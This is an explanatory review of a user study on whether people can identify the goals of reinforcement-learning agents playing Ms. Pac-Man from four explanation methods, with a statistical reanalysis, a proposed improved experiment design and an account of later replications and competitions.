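Each participant answered only four questions per explanation, so an individual's accuracy could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Each combination of screen, agent and explanation received five answers, which gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points, too large to tell reliably which clips or maps worked well. The 400 answers for each explanation are enough to compare the videos with the other explanations.

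The survey included checks that people understood each explanation, and no later checks that they were still paying attention. But inattention could not have produced the ranking, because guessing brings the explanations' scores closer together. If a fifth of participants had guessed throughout, the others would have scored about 60% with DSE, 38% with TRD Summarisation, 30% with OAD and 22% with SARFA.

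The link between time and accuracy is stronger than Towers and colleagues suggest. They write that people who thought for longer "did not have a significantly higher accuracy". But for 100 people, a correlation of 0.325 gives

$$t = \frac{0.325\sqrt{98}}{\sqrt{1 - 0.325^2}} \approx 3.4$$

and a p-value of about 0.001. The correlation is weak, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.49, but it is statistically significant. Right and wrong answers took similar amounts of time with three of the explanations, which may seem to contradict this. Luck plays a large part in any single answer, though, so a comparison of individual answers can miss a difference that appears in people's totals. None of this establishes that more time would have helped the faster participants.

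Education, like experience with AI or the game, had little clear effect. Participants with only secondary education averaged 35.3%, the same as those with a bachelor's degree, and those with a master's averaged 33.8%. Age may be an exception. The 73 participants under 45 averaged 36.6% and the 27 older ones 30.3%, a difference that would be significant by itself (p ≈ 0.02). But 45 is only one of several possible cutoffs, so this is weak evidence.

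Towers and colleagues conclude from their regression that no characteristic predicted performance. However, a standard test of all the characteristics together is just significant (p ≈ 0.04), so they may have mattered a little, although one of the largest effects in the model is estimated from a single person's data.

The similar accuracy on the first and last questions (31.7% and 30.7%) is only weak evidence against a learning effect. Each figure comes from 100 answers, so the real change could be between a fall of about 14 points and a rise of about 12. The thesis's chart of all 16 question positions shows no steady trend. Haste could still have offset any gains from practice, since people were answering about twice as fast by the end.

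Towers infers from the flat average that seeing one explanation did not help people with the next. A better test would compare, for example, the OAD answers of people who had already seen the videos with those of people who had not. Either way, the random order keeps any such help from biasing the ranking, because no explanation came systematically early or late.

### One game and four networks

Towers acknowledges that the results may not hold outside video games, because people might examine an agent's decisions more carefully when mistakes have consequences. Towers expects the explanation methods to need few changes, since every reinforcement-learning agent takes actions and collects rewards over time. This suggests the methods could produce explanations in other settings, but people might not understand them equally well.

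Ms. Pac-Man seems to suit video particularly well. The whole maze fits on one screen, an agent's priorities often show within seconds, and 97 of the 100 participants had played the game. An agent that controls a data centre's cooling might take hours to reveal its goal, and its behaviour would consist of changing temperatures and settings, so a chart could be easier to follow than a video.

The study also trained only one network for each goal. Its result for Survive, for example, measures how well people recognised the goal of one agent, which may have had habits that another agent with the same reward would lack. Testing several agents per goal, even within Ms. Pac-Man, would show how much this matters.

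Other research still uses similar settings. *ReShap*, from November 2026, also used Atari games for its human study. Its participants predicted actions and rated how much they trusted agents in pairs of gameplay clips.

### Changes to the test

Towers and colleagues would make four changes if they ran the survey again:

- Write clearer descriptions of the task and explanations. Towers suggests a pilot study for this.
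- Ask five or six questions per explanation instead of four, or show each person three explanations with ten to twelve questions each.
- Add attention checks throughout.
- Train the agents for longer with stronger algorithms.

A longer survey looks feasible. People answered faster once they were familiar with an explanation, so extra questions about it would take relatively little time. In the user study for *TraCE* (2026), a method for explaining how models interpret video, 50 people recruited through Prolific each answered 57 questions, including two attention checks, in about 27 minutes on average.

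These changes would make the scores more reliable, but would not separate content from medium. For that, each kind of content has to appear in each medium:

| Medium | The next move only | The next five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A sentence giving the move | A sentence listing everything Ms. Pac-Man does and meets |
| Still image | An arrow on the screen | Her path drawn on the screen |
| Video | A clip of one move | A clip of the whole five seconds |

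Researchers could restore the game to the chosen screen and let the agent play on, so that all three explanations in a column described the same events. Comparing the columns would then show how much seeing further ahead helps, and comparing the rows would show how much the medium matters. The text would have to include incidental events as well as important ones, because a sentence that mentioned only dots would give away the goal.

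Three more conditions would supply the missing controls: the screen alone, a DSE clip, and a clip of the same agent from a random moment. Comparing the DSE clip with the random one would show how much the similarity search contributes. Comparing the DSE clip with the agent's real continuation would show how much is lost by using a similar situation instead of the actual one.

An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% accuracy requires about 385 answers per condition. Nine conditions would need about 3,500 answers, or roughly 100 people answering 36 questions each. The real number would be higher because answers from the same person or about the same screen are not independent. Testing whether video helps more with one kind of content than the other would take about twice as many answers per condition.

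The design also needs an upper limit on performance. Rachum and colleagues plan to compare each method with a language model that has no explanation and with a "cheat oracle", a model that receives a plain description of the fault. In the goal test, experts who watched whole episodes could provide the upper limit. If even they could not identify an agent's goal, researchers should replace the agent before concluding that the explanation is at fault.

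### Replications and the planned competition

In the June 2025 thesis, Towers planned to propose a competition for that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers would submit explanation methods, and a user survey would test them all on the same problem to produce a leaderboard. Towers hoped to repeat the competition every year with harder problems, but it does not appear to have taken place. None of the 18 competitions accepted by NeurIPS (2025) or the 16 listed by NeurIPS (2026) concerned explanations of reinforcement-learning agents. The 2026 competition with the closest title is the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which is listed under foundation models and reasoning.

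No replication of the goal-identification test seems to have appeared by December 2026. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues listed this study and three earlier ones that compare several explanation methods on the same task. Another group could repeat the test cheaply, since the agents' weights, the explanation code and the anonymised answers are online, and the original participants were paid £500 in total.
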